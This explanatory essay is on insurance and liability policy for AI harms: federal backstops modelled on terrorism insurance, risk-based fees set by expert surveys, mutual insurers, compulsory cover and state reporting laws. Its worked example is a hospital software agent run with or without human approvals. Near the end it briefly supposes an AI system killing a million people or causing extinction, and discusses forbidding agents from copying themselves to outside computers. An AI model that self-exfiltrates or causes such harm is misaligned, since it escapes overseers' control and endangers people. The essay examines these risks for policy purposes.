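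Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the government charges nothing in advance and collects afterward through a surcharge on commercial insurance. If an attack caused $20 billion in insured losses and the government paid $5 billion of them, it would have to recover $7 billion, or 140 percent of its payment. Neither the government nor insurers have to pay for insured losses above $100 billion, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*.

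The programme made terrorism cover widely available, and 60 to 80 percent of businesses buy it, depending on the measure. A similar law for AI could require insurers to offer the cover that their new exclusions remove. Trout and colleagues add that a government that commits itself before a disaster can ask for something in return, such as security standards or contributions to a fund.

But the terrorism programme has not led to a private market that can manage without it. Congress meant it to last three years, and it has now lasted 24. Senator Crapo's office reports in *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* that when the programme lapsed for 12 days at the end of 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically. Insurers have now filed AI exclusions with state regulators too, so cover that depended on a federal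 AI programme could end just as quickly if the programme lapsed. The terrorism programme expires at the end of 2027. Hemenway (2026) reports in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that the Senate voted in September to extend it to 2034, but the House had passed a different bill.

The government has never had to pay a claim under the programme. By the same method as before, 24 years without a certified attack are compatible with a yearly chance of one of about 12 percent, so this record does not show that the free cover is worth little.

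Free terrorism cover probably does less harm than free cover for AI agents would, because an office landlord has little influence over whether terrorists attack, while a deployer decides what its agent may do.

### What the public should charge

A government may end up paying for a disaster even if it sold no insurance. Trout argues that no government can credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a critical industry fail. If that is right, the public already insures AI developers for free, and charging them for that coverage would be an improvement.

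The size and design of the charge make a large difference. Suppose the software company's agent saves it $800,000 a year in wages. Without approvals, the agent's expected harm is $1 million, which is more than it saves. With approvals, the expected harm falls to $500,000 and the engineers cost $200,000, leaving a net gain of $100,000. The table counts the company and its insurer together and leaves out the insurer's expenses.

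| Policy | Yearly cost without approvals | Yearly cost with approvals | What the company does | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public cover | $60,000 | $230,000 | Uses the agent without approvals | −$200,000 |
| Free public cover above $60 million | $60,000 | $230,000 | Uses the agent without approvals | −$200,000 |
| Public cover for a flat fee of $940,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,170,000 | Stops using the agent | $0 |
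| Public cover for a fee based on risk | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | Uses the agent with approvals | $100,000 |
| A law requiring approvals, with no public cover | Illegal | $230,000 | Uses the agent with approvals | $100,000 |

Free public cover compensates the hospitals and patients, but the company has as little reason to be careful as it had when bankruptcy limited its losses. The cover could still increase autonomy if hospitals had refused to accept unsupervised updates because they feared that nobody would compensate them.

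A flat fee stops the company from using a dangerous agent, but gives it no reason to make the agent safer. Nuclear indemnity fees have had this weakness. Trout notes that the government set them by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant.

Only the risk-based fee makes the company consider both whether to use the agent and how closely to supervise it. To set such a fee, a government needs a good estimate of the risk. Trout proposes a compulsory programme in which developers of the largest models pay a fee for each training run. The fee would be based on a regular survey of experts, including the developers.

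The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for answers that turn out to be surprisingly common. Suppose it asks whether a training run has more than a 1 percent chance of leading to a disaster. Respondents predict on average that 25 percent will answer yes, but 40 percent do. The main part of the score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

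yes: ln(0.40 / 0.25) ≈ 0.47

no: ln(0.60 / 0.75) ≈ −0.22

The idea is that people who hold an opinion tend to expect others to share it, so honest respondents can expect to score best if most of the others are honest too. Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when the government calculates that developer's fee, and making sure that independent experts greatly outnumber developers.

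These precautions address dishonesty, but they cannot correct a mistake that most experts share. For the software company, an estimate of 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent would reduce the calculated value of the approvals from $500,000 to about $77,000, and the company would drop them. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Trout would spend the fees partly on safety research, through a matching formula that rewards projects with many backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $1 million, the project gets $1 million. If four developers give $250,000 each, it gets $4 million, of which the government pays $3 million. This encourages developers to fund research that would help all of them.

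The fee's main drawback as a way to influence autonomy is that it depends on how a model is trained. If a hospital software company stopped requiring approval for its agent's actions, the developer's fee would stay the same. To influence that decision, the government would have to charge deployers too, at least those whose agents could cause very large losses.

### Who would sell compulsory cover

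A legal duty to buy $1 billion of private insurance could have the same effect as the risk-based public fee, if insurers would sell the cover and price it accurately. At present they probably wouldn't sell it, since even OpenAI reportedly found less than a third of that amount. The requirement would in practice ban the hospital agent, including the version with approvals, which is worth having.

A smaller requirement would be easier to meet but would do little good. If the law raised the company's limit from $10 million to $50 million, the approvals would save the company and its insurer $50,000 instead of $30,000, which is still only a quarter of what the approvals cost.

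Poorly priced compulsory insurance could even make firms less careful. Shavell describes a utility with $200 million in net worth that must buy $1 billion of liability cover. If the insurer cannot see how well the utility trains its workers, the utility may spend less on training than it would have with its own $200 million at risk. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) reaches the same conclusion about compulsory cover in general when insurers cannot observe care. The law could require large assets instead, but this would exclude smaller firms that were willing and easily able to pay for the expected harm.

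To try to solve these problems, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes requiring only a few major AI developers to insure, and only against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The hope is that they would form a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). Members would have reason to inspect one another because each would help pay for the others' disasters. Under the proposal, a developer could not meet the requirement through its own captive insurer.

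A mutual would have an advantage over a general duty to insure because it would not need to persuade private insurers to take the risk. But its members would be fierce rivals with secrets to protect, and they might agree to be lenient with each other. Nuclear operators mostly serve separate regions and have fewer secrets to protect. The article's plan also concerns what developers build, so it would affect deployers only if the mutual required its members to restrict what customers' agents may do.

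### Harm that no fund could cover

Some harms would exceed any public fund. In a Noema essay, Weil imagines an AI system killing a million people. At $10 million per life, close to the figures American agencies use to assess safety rules, the harm would be $10 trillion. A government could pay only part of that, and money would not replace the people who died.

If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Trout accepts that governments, too, are judgment-proof against such risks, but he argues that the fee could still make developers careful because they would pay it before the training run.

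This is a good reply in principle, but the fees would be enormous. Suppose experts put the chance that a training run leads to human extinction at 1 in 100,000. With eight billion lives valued at $10 million each, the fee would be $800 billion. At 1 in a million, it would be $80 billion. Either amount would stop nearly any developer, so the fee would work as a ban, and a government that wanted a ban could pass one directly. If the government lowered the fee to something developers could pay, it would no longer reflect the expected harm.

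For risks of this kind, direct safety rules seem more useful than any form of insurance. For example, a rule could forbid developers from letting an agent copy itself to outside computers, and no one would need to agree on a monetary value for human extinction first.

### Safety rules and current law

Safety rules also help with smaller disasters. A law requiring approvals would lead the software company to the same result as a risk-based fee, without the government having to calculate the fee. But Shavell points out that the regulator has to know which precautions are worthwhile, and that a firm that follows the rules still does not pay for the harm that remains. If the hospital agent saved only $600,000 a year, the company would keep using it under the law, because its own costs are $230,000. The total cost to society would be $700,000, however, for a net loss of $100,000 a year. Shavell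 suggests that a combination of policies would work best.

Researchers dispute how large a role liability should play. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees with three other researchers who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators write proper rules. Trout expects compulsory insurance to help regulators by producing better estimates of risk, but does not consider it a full substitute for rules.

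American lawmakers have so far chosen reports and audits, and none of the main measures appears to require AI developers to carry insurance. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Reuters reported in December.

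These measures could give insurers some of the information they lack, particularly if developers have to share the audits and incident reports with them. But they apply to the companies that build the most capable models. The software company in the example only uses a model, so none of these laws would require it to report its agent's near misses or get approval for the updates it sends to hospitals.
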